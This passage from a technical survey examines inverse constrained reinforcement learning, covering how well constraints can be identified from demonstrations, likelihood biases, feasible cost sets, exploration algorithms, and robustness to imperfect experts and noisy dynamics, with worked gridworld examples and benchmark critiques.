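A learner that knows the reward can work out that (2,1) is forbidden, since the expert gave up 2 points to avoid it. The middle row must be allowed because the expert used it. But the demonstrations contain no information about the top row. Any route through it takes at least 6 steps, so an optimal expert would avoid it even if it were allowed. Each of the three top cells could be forbidden or permitted, which gives eight possible constraint sets, and the expert's path is optimal under all of them. More demonstrations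 don't help, because an optimal expert repeats the same path.

Demonstrations of other tasks on the same map could show whether some of these cells are constrained. With only one task, the learner needs an extra rule to choose among the eight.

### What the likelihood prefers

The maximum-entropy likelihood, which makes a permitted path's probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$ for a total reward of r, is an obvious candidate for that rule. Set β to 1 and count only paths that never visit a cell twice. There are 11 of these: one with 2 steps, three with 4, five with 6 and two with 8. If nothing is forbidden, the expert's path has probability

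$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-2}+3e^{-4}+5e^{-6}+2e^{-8}}\approx 0.090.$$

Forbidding (2,1) leaves the expert's path and three 6-step paths, so the probability rises to

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+3e^{-6}}\approx 0.711.$$

All three of the 6-step paths cross (2,3). If that cell is forbidden too, only the expert's path remains, and its probability is 1.

| Forbidden cells | Paths left | Probability of the expert's path |
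|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.090 |
| (2,1), the true constraint | 4 | 0.711 |
| (2,1) and (1,3) | 2 | 0.881 |
| (2,1) and (3,3) | 2 | 0.881 |
| Any of the other five sets that fit | 1 | 1 |

The true constraint has the lowest likelihood of the eight constraint sets that fit the demonstrations. Ten identical demonstrations would have a probability of 0.033 under the true constraint and 1 under five of the larger sets, so over-constraining with any of those five would raise the likelihood by a factor of 30.

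This happens because the expert is closer to optimal than the model assumes. With β at 1, the model predicts that 29% of runs will pass through the top row, so when none do, their absence counts as evidence that those cells are forbidden. An expert that wandered that often would soon show that the top cells are allowed, since the chance of thirty demonstrations all missing (1,3) would be only 0.2%. An expert that makes harmless detours is therefore more useful for identifying a constraint than a perfect one. The benchmark's gridworld experts come from policy iteration and take few such detours.

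Raising β to match a near-perfect expert removes most of the bias. At β = 3, the expert's path has probability 0.993 under the true constraint, so the larger sets gain almost no likelihood, but the likelihood still can't identify the true one. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their equations and assume the scale of the reward accounts for it. A reward on the wrong scale can therefore cause the same error as a wrong β.

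### Rules that keep the constraint small

In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues describe the usual goal as recovering the smallest constraint set that best explains the expert's behaviour. In the 3-by-3 grid, this rule correctly picks only (2,1). It treats a cell as allowed unless the expert gave up reward to avoid it. If the designer had also forbidden (2,3), the demonstrations would be identical, so the rule would still pick only (2,1) and miss the second constraint.

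The smallest set may not be unique either. Add a fourth column and move the goal to (4,1), so that the direct route crosses two forbidden cells, (2,1) and (3,1). The expert again takes the middle row, now in 5 steps. Forbidding either cell blocks the direct route, and no other route takes fewer than 5 steps. Two different one-cell constraints therefore explain the expert's route equally well, and each misses one of the two forbidden cells.

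A stopping threshold, such as the 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, is a practical substitute for searching through all possible sets. Suppose their search can forbid only single cells in the 3-by-3 grid and receives demonstrations from the optimal expert. It first adds (2,1), which 87% of the expected paths would cross, and the divergence between predicted and demonstrated paths falls by 2.07. The next candidate is (2,3), which 29% of the remaining expected paths would cross. Forbidding it would reduce the divergence by 0.34, well above the threshold, so the search adds it and over-constrains. Any threshold between 0.34 and 2.07 would have given the right answer, but a user who doesn't know the true constraint can't identify that range. The value of 0.1 worked on the 9-by-9 grid partly because the demonstrations there came from the noisy expert that the model assumes.

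One can also subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each forbidden cell. This amounts to a prior belief about how common constraints are. A penalty of 2.2 per cell, for example, corresponds to believing in advance that each cell has a 10% chance of being forbidden. In the 3-by-3 grid, the result depends on how many copies of the expert's path the learner receives:

- With one demonstration, the learner forbids nothing, because forbidding (2,1) improves the log-likelihood by only 2.07.
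- With two to six, it forbids exactly (2,1).
- With seven or more, it also forbids (2,3), because the gain of 0.34 per demonstration now adds up to more than the penalty.

A penalty that grows with the number of demonstrations would avoid the last problem, but the user would still have to choose how large to make it. Scobee and Sastry decided against penalising size because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. They also mention restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, which requires knowing the system well enough to be confident that the library contains the true constraint.

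All of these rules can miss forbidden cells that don't affect the expert's path. Scobee and Sastry give this explanation for the floor squares their method missed in the experiment with human walkers. The squares it marked already made visits to the rest of the obstacle unlikely, so marking more would have barely improved the fit. Finding the others would have required a lower threshold, which could have added to the three false constraints it had already inferred.

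### The 7-by-7 recovery experiment

Liu and colleagues ran the four baselines on the benchmark's 7-by-7 maps and drew the learned constraints next to the true ones.

BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they learned differed substantially from the true ones and were too large in most settings. The terms that MECL and VICRL use to keep the constraint small had little effect. Without a count of wrongly marked cells, the maps can't show which method came closest to the true constraint.

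The way these algorithms train is a likely cause. Suppose that in an early round the learner visits a harmless cell that the expert never enters. The update raises the cost of that cell, and the next policy avoids it. Since neither the learner nor the expert now goes there, nothing in the data can lower its cost again. MECL's size penalty covers only the trajectories of the expert and the learner, and VICRL's corresponding term covers only state-action pairs in the dataset, so neither applies directly to a cell that both agents avoid. Once the two policies match, the main training signal also cancels out, and any unnecessary bans remain.

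The experiment is strong evidence against judging a constraint by the policy it produces, because three of the four algorithms would have looked successful on a test of behaviour alone. However, the experiment covers only four small maps. Its experts also rarely stray from the best route, so much of each map may be as uninformative as the top row of the 3-by-3 grid.

### Describing every cost that fits

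In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) try to recover all the cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour instead of choosing one. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal when that cost is imposed. Their feasible cost set contains only the feasible cost functions that penalise as few state-action pairs as possible.

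Three quantities define the set. $Q^c(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. $V^c(s)$ is the expected total cost of following the expert from state s. The reward advantage, $A^r(s,a)$, is how much more reward the agent would earn by taking action a once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. A cost function belongs to the set if it meets these conditions in every state:

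| Action | How to recognise it | Condition on its cost |
|---|---|---|
| One the expert takes | $\pi_E(a\mid s)>0$ | $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$ |
| One the expert avoids although it would earn more | $\pi_E(a\mid s)=0,\ A^r(s,a)>0$ | $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$ |
| One the expert avoids that would earn no more | $\pi_E(a\mid s)=0,\ A^r(s,a)\le 0$ | $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$ |

An action that would earn more reward than the expert's must carry extra cost, since otherwise the expert could have done better by taking it. The last condition comes from the preference for small constraints, because putting a cost on an unrewarding action would still leave the expert optimal but isn't needed to explain the expert's behavior.

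With a hard constraint, the expert never incurs any cost, so $V^c$ is zero. If an action would earn more reward than the expert's, its cost can be its reward advantage multiplied by any positive number, up to the model's maximum cost. The demonstrations can show that such an action is forbidden but not how large its cost is.

In the 3-by-3 grid, these conditions correctly leave the top row free of cost, but they handle (2,1) less well. Suppose an agent in that cell would continue to the goal. Moving right from the start then takes 2 fewer steps than the expert's route, so this move must have a cost. But moving down from (2,2) into (2,1) and then right takes 2 steps, as many as the expert needs from (2,2). The advantage is zero, so the last condition rules out any extra cost for this move. The feasible cost set therefore bans entering (2,1) from the left but not from above. The true constraint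 bans both, so it isn't in the set even though it explains the expert's behavior.

Yue and colleagues treat such ties inconsistently. In their informal explanation, a route is forbidden if it earns the same reward as the expert's but doesn't overlap with it, while their formal conditions require no cost for that route. The formal version is safer if the expert might have picked at random among equally good routes.

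Soft constraints require the extra assumption that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the expert chose randomly between a low-cost action and a high-cost one, its average cost would not reveal the cost of each action. Yue and colleagues prove that if some other action would yield more reward, the expert must have used up its entire cost limit. Otherwise, it could have taken that action occasionally and increased its reward without exceeding the limit. Any action with both higher reward and higher cost than the expert's would therefore push the total cost over the limit.

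### Exploring to find the constraint

To apply these conditions, the learner must know the dynamics and the expert's policy. Yue and colleagues study a learner that starts with neither and collects data by exploring the environment. In every state it visits, it also observes which action the expert would take. This provides much more information than a fixed set of demonstrations, because the learner can find out what the expert would do in states the expert never visits.

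The learner can then put a limit on how wrong its cost estimate may be. With high probability, the error for a state-action pair after N visits is at most

$$\mathcal{C}(s,a)=\min\left\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}},\ C_{\max}\right\},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost and ℓ grows slowly with N. Visiting a pair four times as often roughly halves the bound. The factor σ gets larger as the smallest positive reward advantage gets smaller, because it takes precise estimates to tell a slightly better action from an equally good one. Constraints that cost the expert little reward are therefore the hardest to detect.

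Yue and colleagues propose two algorithms that use this bound to guide exploration. BEAR (bounded error aggregate reduction) uses the bound as a reward to train a policy that visits the pairs with the greatest uncertainty. It then collects data with that policy, updates the bounds and repeats until the remaining error is small enough.

BEAR explores places that could never matter, such as the top row of the 3-by-3 grid. PCSE (policy-constrained strategic exploration) considers only policies whose estimated cost is close to the lowest achievable. These policies must also earn more than the best policy under the current constraint estimate, by a margin that shrinks as the estimates improve. New data are most useful on routes that earn more than the expert's, because an undetected constraint would have to lie on one of them.

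For BEAR, the number of samples needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\check\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable error and $\check\sigma$ is a slightly larger version of σ. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the bound. The factor σ also depends on γ, so the whole expression grows roughly with $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes it about 64 times larger. PCSE's bound is never worse and can be much smaller when other actions cost clearly more than the best one. These are worst-case guarantees about recovering the feasible cost set. They don't guarantee that the learner will find the true constraint within it.

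*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares learning a cost with learning a correction to the reward, the approach that Hugessen and colleagues proposed. Its upper bound on the data needed is larger for learning a cost by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when γ is 0.9, because the learner has to estimate reward advantages first. A comparison of upper bounds doesn't prove that one approach needs more data in practice, but in the paper's four gridworlds the reward correction converged faster in the environment where it was learned.

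Yue and colleagues compared two exploration algorithms, BEAR and PCSE, with four common methods (random, ε-greedy, maximum-entropy and upper-confidence-bound) on four 7-by-7 grids. The agent can move in eight directions, 5% of its moves go in a random direction, and it earns 1 point at the target. PCSE needed the fewest samples, but all six methods ended with similar performance, so better exploration made learning faster without changing what the learner could identify.

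On two of the four grids, the learner recovered only part of the true constraint. Yue and colleagues explain that the missing cells don't affect the expert's best policy because entering them would not have earned more reward. Liu and colleagues' experiment had the opposite error, with learned constraints that were mostly too large. Much of the difference probably comes from the extra information available to a learner that can query the expert's action anywhere, since it has less need to guess about places that nobody visits.

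The overlap score in these results is a weighted version of intersection over union. It equals the unweighted version when costs are 0 and 1, and it drops below zero, towards −1, when the two constraints share no cells. Larger learned costs can raise the score even if the learner finds the same cells. Suppose the true constraint gives 10 cells a cost of 1 and the learner finds 4 of them. Applying the formula cell by cell gives 0.40 if each learned cost is 1 and 0.77 if each is 5. Reporting precision and recall as well would show that the learner found the same cells in both cases.

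Yue and colleagues also ran PCSE in a continuous 5 m by 5 m maze with one forbidden 1 m by 1 m cell. They plotted the inferred constraint and the training curves but gave no overlap score, so this test is mainly evidence that the method can run outside a grid.

A benchmark designer can avoid penalising a learner for missing cells that no method could find. Starting from the true constraint, the designer removes one forbidden cell, checks whether the expert's path is still optimal, and puts the cell back if it isn't. Repeating this for every cell leaves a minimal sufficient version of the constraint. There may be several such versions, as in the four-column example, so a fair score would accept any of them. The designer can report recall against the full constraint separately, since the removed cells may matter for an agent with a different goal.

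### Why a single wall is a weak test

The benchmark's robot tasks test whether a method can find one boundary on the x-axis among many inputs. This is difficult, but success provides little evidence that the method can identify a constraint with a more complicated shape.

Nobody tests what a learner infers about positions beyond the constraint's boundary. On Blocked Half-Cheetah, the true constraint forbids every position below −3. Suppose it forbade only the strip between −5 and −3. The robot can't move 2 units in one step, so it would have to enter the strip to get any further. The expert would behave the same way under either constraint, as would a learner that had found the limit at −3, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the two constraints. A neural network that has learned a high cost just below −3 may well extend it to −10, which is correct under the benchmark's constraint but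 would be wrong under the alternative.

The region in front of the wall can also be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues estimated the Blocked Ant limit at −2.05 instead of −3, using one trajectory and a method that searched only for a single threshold that every demonstrated position satisfied. The Ant therefore can't have gone below −2.05 in that trajectory. It stopped about one unit short of the wall, so its positions are consistent with any limit between −3 and −2.05.

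The method did better on other tasks, estimating 0.048 for a Swimmer task with a true limit of 0.04 and exactly 64 for a quadcopter task with a true limit of 64. Identification is much easier once the user has specified the form of the constraint, because the learner has to find only one number. Finding that number still depends on the expert coming close to the limit. Even then, if a moving robot can't stop in time, the learned limit may not be at the wall it must avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes constraint inference as recovering a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, instead of the true failure set.

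Liu and colleagues provide a useful check for the robot tasks by plotting VICRL's average learned cost against the robot's x-position, next to a histogram of the positions the robot visited in testing. Where the histogram is empty, the cost curve can't be checked against the test runs. Anyone publishing a learned constraint for a robot could add the expert's positions to the same plot to show how close the demonstrations came to the limit.

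The continuous mazes built by Zhang and colleagues are a better test of identification because an obstacle has a shape as well as an edge, and a learner can get part of the shape right. The overlap between the constraint learned by CF-KKT and the true one ranged from 0.590 in the Obstacle maze to 0.815 in Disk. The 2024 offline method scored 0.276 and 0.428 in the same two mazes. Both methods might well have looked adequate in a task with one straight wall, where they only had to stop the robot at roughly the right place.

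## Testing with experts that err or break the constraint

The benchmark's standard demonstrations never break the true constraint because its designers, Liu and colleagues, discard every run that does. Nobody could filter recordings of people this way without already knowing the constraint. Liu and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that experts always obey the constraint and maximise reward.

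Some demonstrations may break the true constraint, others may obey it but earn too little reward, and there may be too few demonstrations overall. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the last problem.

| Fault | Usual error in the learned constraint | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Under-constraining | A dataset without violations becomes less likely |
| Safe runs with too little reward | Over-constraining, if the expert has fixed habits | The false evidence gets stronger |
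| Too few demonstrations | Over-constraining | The error shrinks |

### How each fault misleads the learner

Under a hard constraint, a single violation in the demonstrations gives the true constraint a likelihood of zero, because the likelihood of a dataset is the product of the likelihoods of its demonstrations. In the 3-by-3 grid, suppose 99 of 100 demonstrations take the expert's detour through the middle row and one cuts through the forbidden cell (2,1). The true constraint is then less likely than a constraint that forbids nothing, which has a likelihood of about $10^{-104}$. If 1% of an expert's runs contain a violation, the chance that 100 demonstrations include at least one such run is 63%.

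A neural network's scores never quite reach zero, so it can compromise. Suppose the learner gives (2,1) a score between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of every path through that cell by the score, and treats all other cells as allowed. The best-fitting score is the one that makes the model predict as many crossings as the data contain. Without a constraint, the model expects 87% of paths to cross (2,1), so the score stays low until violations are very common:

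| Demonstrations that cross (2,1) | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.58 |

A safe expert who wastes reward causes the opposite error. Suppose the expert always walks up to the top row, along it and down again, taking 6 steps when 4 would do. A learner given the reward function infers that the middle cell, (2,2), is also forbidden, because the expert gives up 2 points by avoiding it. An expert who was banned from (2,2) would produce the same runs, so no number of demonstrations of this task can distinguish the habit from a ban.

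Lowering β to model an expert that is bad at getting reward doesn't help much when the expert makes the same mistake every time, because the model treats mistakes as random. At β = 0, if only (2,1) is forbidden, all four permitted paths are equally likely, so each demonstration has a probability of 1/4. Forbidding (2,2) as well raises that probability to 1, which multiplies the likelihood of ten demonstrations by about a million.

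An expert that varies its route can earn just as little reward but provide far more useful demonstrations. Three permitted routes take 6 steps. If the expert picks one of them at random each time, ten demonstrations will almost certainly visit every permitted cell, leaving (2,1) as the only candidate for the forbidden cell. The expert's average reward is therefore a poor measure of how much a learner can infer from the data.

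Even the wandering expert is misleading when there are too few demonstrations. Two demonstrations have a one in three chance of following the same route, which leaves a permitted cell unvisited. The chance that five demonstrations all follow the same route is about 1%.

### The 20, 50 and 80% experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of violations in the expert data on all five robot tasks. They inserted random actions while recording the expert, which made some trajectories cross the limit. They trained the four baselines on datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories contained a violation, and tracked the violation rate and the feasible reward during training.

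As the share of violating demonstrations grew, the learners' violation rates rose significantly and their feasible rewards fell. GACL and BC2L worsened most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance dropped markedly when 80% of the demonstrations were violating. The paper gives these results only as training curves, with no table of final scores, so later methods can't be compared with them precisely.

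With clean demonstrations, GACL had far fewer violations than MECL on Half-Cheetah, so a user who expects imperfect data shouldn't choose a method by its score on clean data.

MECL, like the grid calculation, fits a score by maximum likelihood, so its drop at 80% is roughly what the calculation would suggest. But the calculation doesn't explain why GACL and BC2L did worse, and neither do Liu and colleagues.

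The main weakness of the design is that random actions make the expert inefficient as well as unsafe. A robot that moves its legs at random covers less ground and may also cross the constraint boundary. If the learner then earns less reward, the cause could be the expert's violations, which weaken the evidence for the true constraint, or the expert's lost reward, which suggests constraints that don't exist.

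The percentages also count trajectories, not time steps. A Half-Cheetah run counts as one violating trajectory whether the robot spends one step beyond −3 or 900, although 900 steps provide far more evidence that the region is allowed.

Random violations are a poor model of deliberate ones. Drivers usually speed to arrive sooner, so violations in human data will often come with extra reward. These violations look more like the behaviour of an unconstrained expert, so they are probably more misleading than the same number of random ones.

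### Allowing the expert some violations

Liu and colleagues suggest soft constraints, which an expert follows only with a certain probability, as a promising way to relax the assumption of a perfect expert. The soft-constraint method by Gaurav and colleagues revises the constraint by solving

$$\max_c\ J_c(\Pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le\epsilon,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and Π is a mixture of the policies the learner has found so far. It makes those policies as costly as possible while keeping the expert within the limit. A violating demonstration raises the expert's average cost but doesn't rule out the true constraint.

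The drawback is that the learner may copy the expert's lapses. Suppose the expert commits one violation in 20% of runs, each with a cost of 1. If the limit on average cost per run is 0.2, the true cost function fits the data, and an agent trained under it may also commit a violation in 20% of its runs. Lowering the limit to 0.1 doesn't make the agent any safer, because the learned cost can shrink by the same factor. This result is right if the expert accepted that level of risk, but wrong if the violations were mistakes.

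A soft constraint also doesn't help when the expert wastes reward. The method still searches for a cost that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, so it infers a false constraint from a consistent habit. CF-KKT, the October 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, also relies on an optimal expert and could infer false constraints in the same way.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to soft constraints and random transitions. It learns a set of costs instead of the bans their greedy search learns, so a single run that violates a constraint no longer rules it out.

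### Ranking the demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Their method, PBICRL, looks for penalties that explain the sorting. It models the probability that a person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j as

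$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta \bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta \bar r_j}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the trajectory's average reward per step, including any penalties, and m is a margin. A larger margin means that the better group has to be better by more.

The search makes one change at a time and never has to train a policy. Each change either switches a possible constraint on or off, or slightly adjusts the size or location of a penalty. If the change makes the observed ranking more likely, the search keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one, which allows it to escape from a poor solution.

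Ranking can show whether the expert avoids a cell out of habit or because it is forbidden. If a person puts a quick run through (2,2) in the same group as the expert's detour, or in a better one, the learner has evidence that the cell is allowed. Ranking also makes violations useful, because a run labelled "bad" shows the learner what to avoid.

Papadimitriou and Brown compared PBICRL with the soft-constraint method on versions of Half-Cheetah and Ant in which the robot had to stay short of a line, at 8 for Half-Cheetah and 10 for Ant. PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations. The soft-constraint method received 200 good ones, some of which broke the constraint. The results are averages over five seeds:

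| Task | Method | Mean squared error in the line's location | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Soft constraint | 69.74 | 5.7 hours |
| Half-Cheetah | PBICRL | 0.073 | 55 minutes |
| Ant | Soft constraint | 103.37 | 6.3 hours |
| Ant | PBICRL | 0.20 | 53 minutes |

An error of 69.74 means the estimate was typically about 8.4 units from a line at 8. The soft-constraint method tended to put the line close to where the robot started, which would have forbidden almost everything the expert did. PBICRL was typically off by about 0.3 on Half-Cheetah and 0.4 on Ant.

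This is strong evidence that labels are valuable, but weaker evidence that PBICRL is a better algorithm, because the soft-constraint method did not receive labels showing which runs broke the constraint. A fairer comparison would also give it the labels, for example by removing the bad runs. The search was also limited to a single line, so PBICRL had to find only the line's location and the size of the penalty.

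The margins also help. In a navigation task with two forbidden regions, one ten times worse than the other, Papadimitriou and Brown used 60 demonstrations for each of three groups. Without margins, PBICRL found both constraints but underestimated how bad the worse region was. The estimate improved when they specified that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. They took that ratio from the true penalties, but a person would have to judge it by eye. No experiment in the paper varies how often the person puts a run in the wrong group.

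### Coping with too few demonstrations

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes CA-ICRL, a method that learns a stricter constraint when data are scarce. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 80%, and the method is designed to learn a constraint that has that probability of being at least as strict as the true one.

Like VICRL, the method learns Beta distributions over scores, but it uses a low quantile of each distribution instead of the mean. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second represents about ten times as much data. At 90% confidence, the method would use a score of 0.77 for the first and 0.86 for the second. The constraint therefore loosens as demonstrations accumulate, even if the mean score stays the same.

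The user can also set a minimum reward. If the policy trained under the learned constraint earns less, the method reports that the demonstrations are insufficient, and the user collects more.

Subramanian and colleagues tested this on Blocked Walker with random noise in the robot's movements. At 80% confidence, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations gave higher reward. VICRL had more violations and less reward with each number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward. They found the best balance at 70% to 80%. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot task except the Biased Pendulum.

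These results don't directly test the method's guarantee about the learned constraint. A policy can break the true constraint in fewer than 20% of runs even if the learned constraint is too loose, for instance because the robot rarely gets near the boundary. The guarantee also protects only against constraints that are too loose, so a constraint that forbids everything would satisfy it. The minimum reward is the only check against constraints that are too strict.

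That check can mislead the user if the expert has bad habits. CA-ICRL assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and free of violations. A habitual detour would lead to an overly strict constraint and a low reward, so the check would indicate that more demonstrations are needed. If those contain the same detour, the method would assign more confidence to the false constraint.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, deal with scarce data by generating more. Their method, UAICRL, trains one network to generate trajectories like the expert's and another to generate trajectories like the learner's, then adds both sets of trajectories to the training data. On a 7-by-7 grid, the generated trajectories filled gaps between the demonstrations, and the learned map had fewer unnecessary bans than the one from Anwar and colleagues'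 method.

UAICRL also makes the policy more cautious by limiting the average cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 25%. This measure is called conditional value at risk. Ordinary methods limit the average cost over all outcomes.

Xu and Liu tested UAICRL on the benchmark's robot tasks with 10 demonstrations for Half-Cheetah and 50 for each of the others. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robots' movements and averaged over four seeds. The baseline figures below are the best that any of the four achieved on that measure:

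| Task | Violation rate, best baseline | Violation rate, UAICRL | Feasible reward, best baseline | Feasible reward, UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 29% | 7% | 615 | 1,714 |
| Blocked Ant | 29% | 42% | 965 | 1,314 |
| Blocked Walker | 0% | 0% | 222 | 400 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 88% | 86% | 106 | 177 |
| Biased Pendulum | 87% | 52% | 0.16 | 0.26 |

UAICRL earned the most reward on all five tasks, but it clearly reduced violations on only two, Half-Cheetah and the Pendulum. Those are also the only two tasks where Xu and Liu limited the cost of the worst 25% of outcomes. On the other three, they limited the cost of the worst 95%, which is close to the average cost. Much of the safety improvement may therefore have come from a more cautious policy rather than a more accurate constraint.

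The experiment also doesn't show that UAICRL can handle a bad expert, because the noise was in the robot's movements and not in the expert's decisions. UAICRL uses a network to generate more runs from the expert's data, and it treats them all as safe. If a demonstration broke the constraint, the network would probably generate more runs like it.

### When more demonstrations made results worse

In 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated part of their comparison on Safety-Gymnasium with 80, 160 and 320 human demonstrations instead of the original 40. They used the obstacle task and the task in which a car pushes an object. With more demonstrations, nearly every method generally got worse in reward, in cost or in the balance between them, which suggests that scarcity of demonstrations was not the main problem.

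On the obstacle task, SafeQIL had its best balance with 40 demonstrations. With 320, its average cost plus one standard deviation was slightly higher than that of an agent with no constraint. By the same measure, Anwar and colleagues' method and VICRL often became more dangerous than the unconstrained agent. SAC-GAIL, an imitation method, was the exception and partly recovered with 320 demonstrations.

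Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted. They recorded the extra runs in later sessions, and over several days a person may start steering around the same obstacle differently. A learner then receives conflicting actions for similar states. The original 40 demonstrations had an average cost of zero and gave better results than the larger datasets. Constraint violations could explain that difference only if the later sessions introduced some.

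The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the larger datasets differed from the smaller ones in both size and recording sessions. Training on 40 demonstrations drawn at random from all the sessions would separate the two effects. If those 40 also gave poor results, drift would be the likely cause. If they did as well as the original 40, the cause would be the number of demonstrations, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the settings on the small dataset.

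### A design that varies one fault at a time

None of these experiments varies violations, wasted reward and the number of demonstrations separately. A designer could do so by starting with 100 clean, efficient demonstrations and changing one property at a time:

| Property | Levels | How to make the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a violation | 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% | Replace safe runs with violating runs that earn the same reward |
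| Reward of the safe runs | 100%, 80%, 60% of the best safe expert's | Make one version with a fixed detour and one with varied detours |
| Number of demonstrations | 100, 20, 5 | Draw at random from the same set of runs |

This gives ten datasets, because the two lower reward levels each come in two versions.

Matching the reward of safe and violating runs is easy in a gridworld. In the 3-by-3 grid, the safe route goes up, right, right and down. Going up, right, down and right also takes 4 steps but crosses the forbidden cell. Since both routes earn the same reward, any difference in the learned constraint must come from the violation. For a robot, the designer can record many violating runs and keep those whose total reward is close to the safe expert's. A second set of violating runs that earn more than the safe ones would test deliberate rule-breaking.

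The designer should also control how long each violation lasts. On Half-Cheetah, an agent trained without the constraint could replace the safe expert for 10 steps in one dataset and 200 in another.

The versions with fixed and varied detours need the same average reward. A method that does much worse with the fixed detour wrongly infers constraints from the expert's habits, while one that does equally badly with both fails because the expert's reward is low.

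In the gridworlds, violations should mainly lower recall, while fixed detours and small datasets should mainly lower precision. On robot tasks, the designer can compare the learned limit along the x-axis with the true one.

To make the comparison fairer, researchers should tune each method once, on clean data, and keep those settings for all ten datasets, since a real user wouldn't know which fault the data had. They should also test methods that use rankings with some wrong labels, for example by putting 10% of runs in the wrong group.

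With four algorithms and ten seeds, the ten datasets require 400 training runs per task. At the benchmark's 2 to 4 hours per run, one robot task would take 800 to 1,600 hours of computing. Testing every combination of the levels would require 60 datasets and take six times as long, so it makes sense to test combinations in a gridworld first. One combination should pair violations with low reward, as the random actions did in 2023, to show how much each contributed to the losses in that experiment.

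## Testing a learned constraint under new dynamics

Noisy dynamics, in which the same action can have different results, make a constraint harder to infer even when training and testing use the same environment. Dynamics may also differ between the source environment, where the learner infers the constraint, and the target environment, where an agent has to obey it. For example, the target robot may have weaker brakes or a broken leg, and a constraint that suited the source robot may be wrong for it.

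### Noise in both training and testing

Liu and colleagues tested the four baselines on the benchmark's robot tasks, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the state the simulator produced at each step. The noise had a spread of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. On Half-Cheetah, the methods generally maintained their performance until the noise reached about 0.1. No level between 0.01 and 0.1 was tested, so performance may have started to fall anywhere in that range.

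The paper reports these results only as training curves, but the UAICRL tests described earlier give some idea of the size of the effect. With noise of 0.1, even the best baseline had violations in 29% of Half-Cheetah runs, whereas GACL and VICRL had none without noise.

Moderate noise reduced violations for MECL and BC2L. Liu and colleagues explain that noise leads these methods to learn stricter constraints. The noise probably pushes the learner into states the expert never visited, and the network then raises the cost of those states, which makes the constraint stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

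The same noise level also disrupts some tasks much more than others. In the Biased Pendulum, the best permitted positions form a band only 0.005 wide. If the noise applies equally to every number in the state, a spread of 0.01 is twice the width of that band, but it hardly matters in the cheetah task, where the boundary is 3 units away. Scaling the noise to each task would make the tests more comparable.

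### Why random transitions mislead the standard likelihood

Part of the difficulty is that the maximum-entropy likelihood behind most of these methods holds only for deterministic environments, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. It weights each trajectory by $e^{r}$ (with β set to 1), as if the expert chose the whole trajectory, but in a stochastic environment the expert chooses only the actions.

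Suppose an agent can take a safe route that always earns −4 or a shortcut across ice. The shortcut earns −2 if the agent keeps its footing, which happens 10% of the time, and −8 if it slips. On average the shortcut earns −7.4, so a sensible expert avoids it even if no rule forbids it. The learner then sees ten demonstrations, all on the safe route, and has to decide whether the shortcut is forbidden:

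| How the model predicts the expert | Predicted use of the shortcut, if allowed | How much a ban raises the likelihood of ten safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each trajectory by $e^{r}$ | 88% | 1.8 billion times |
| Also multiply by the transition probabilities | 43% | About 280 times |
| Weight each action by its expected reward | 3% | 1.4 times |

The first model assumes the expert could choose to cross without slipping, so under it the expert's caution is overwhelming evidence of a constraint. Adding the transition probabilities helps, but the model still predicts that the expert will take the risk far too often. Only the last model accounts for the fact that the expert has to decide before knowing whether it will slip.

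That last model is an example of maximum causal entropy. In general it computes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}}e^{Q(s,a)},$$

and gives each allowed action the probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. The average over the next state, s′, accounts for luck. Banning an action still lowers V and makes the remaining actions more likely, so the learner can infer constraints by maximum likelihood as before.

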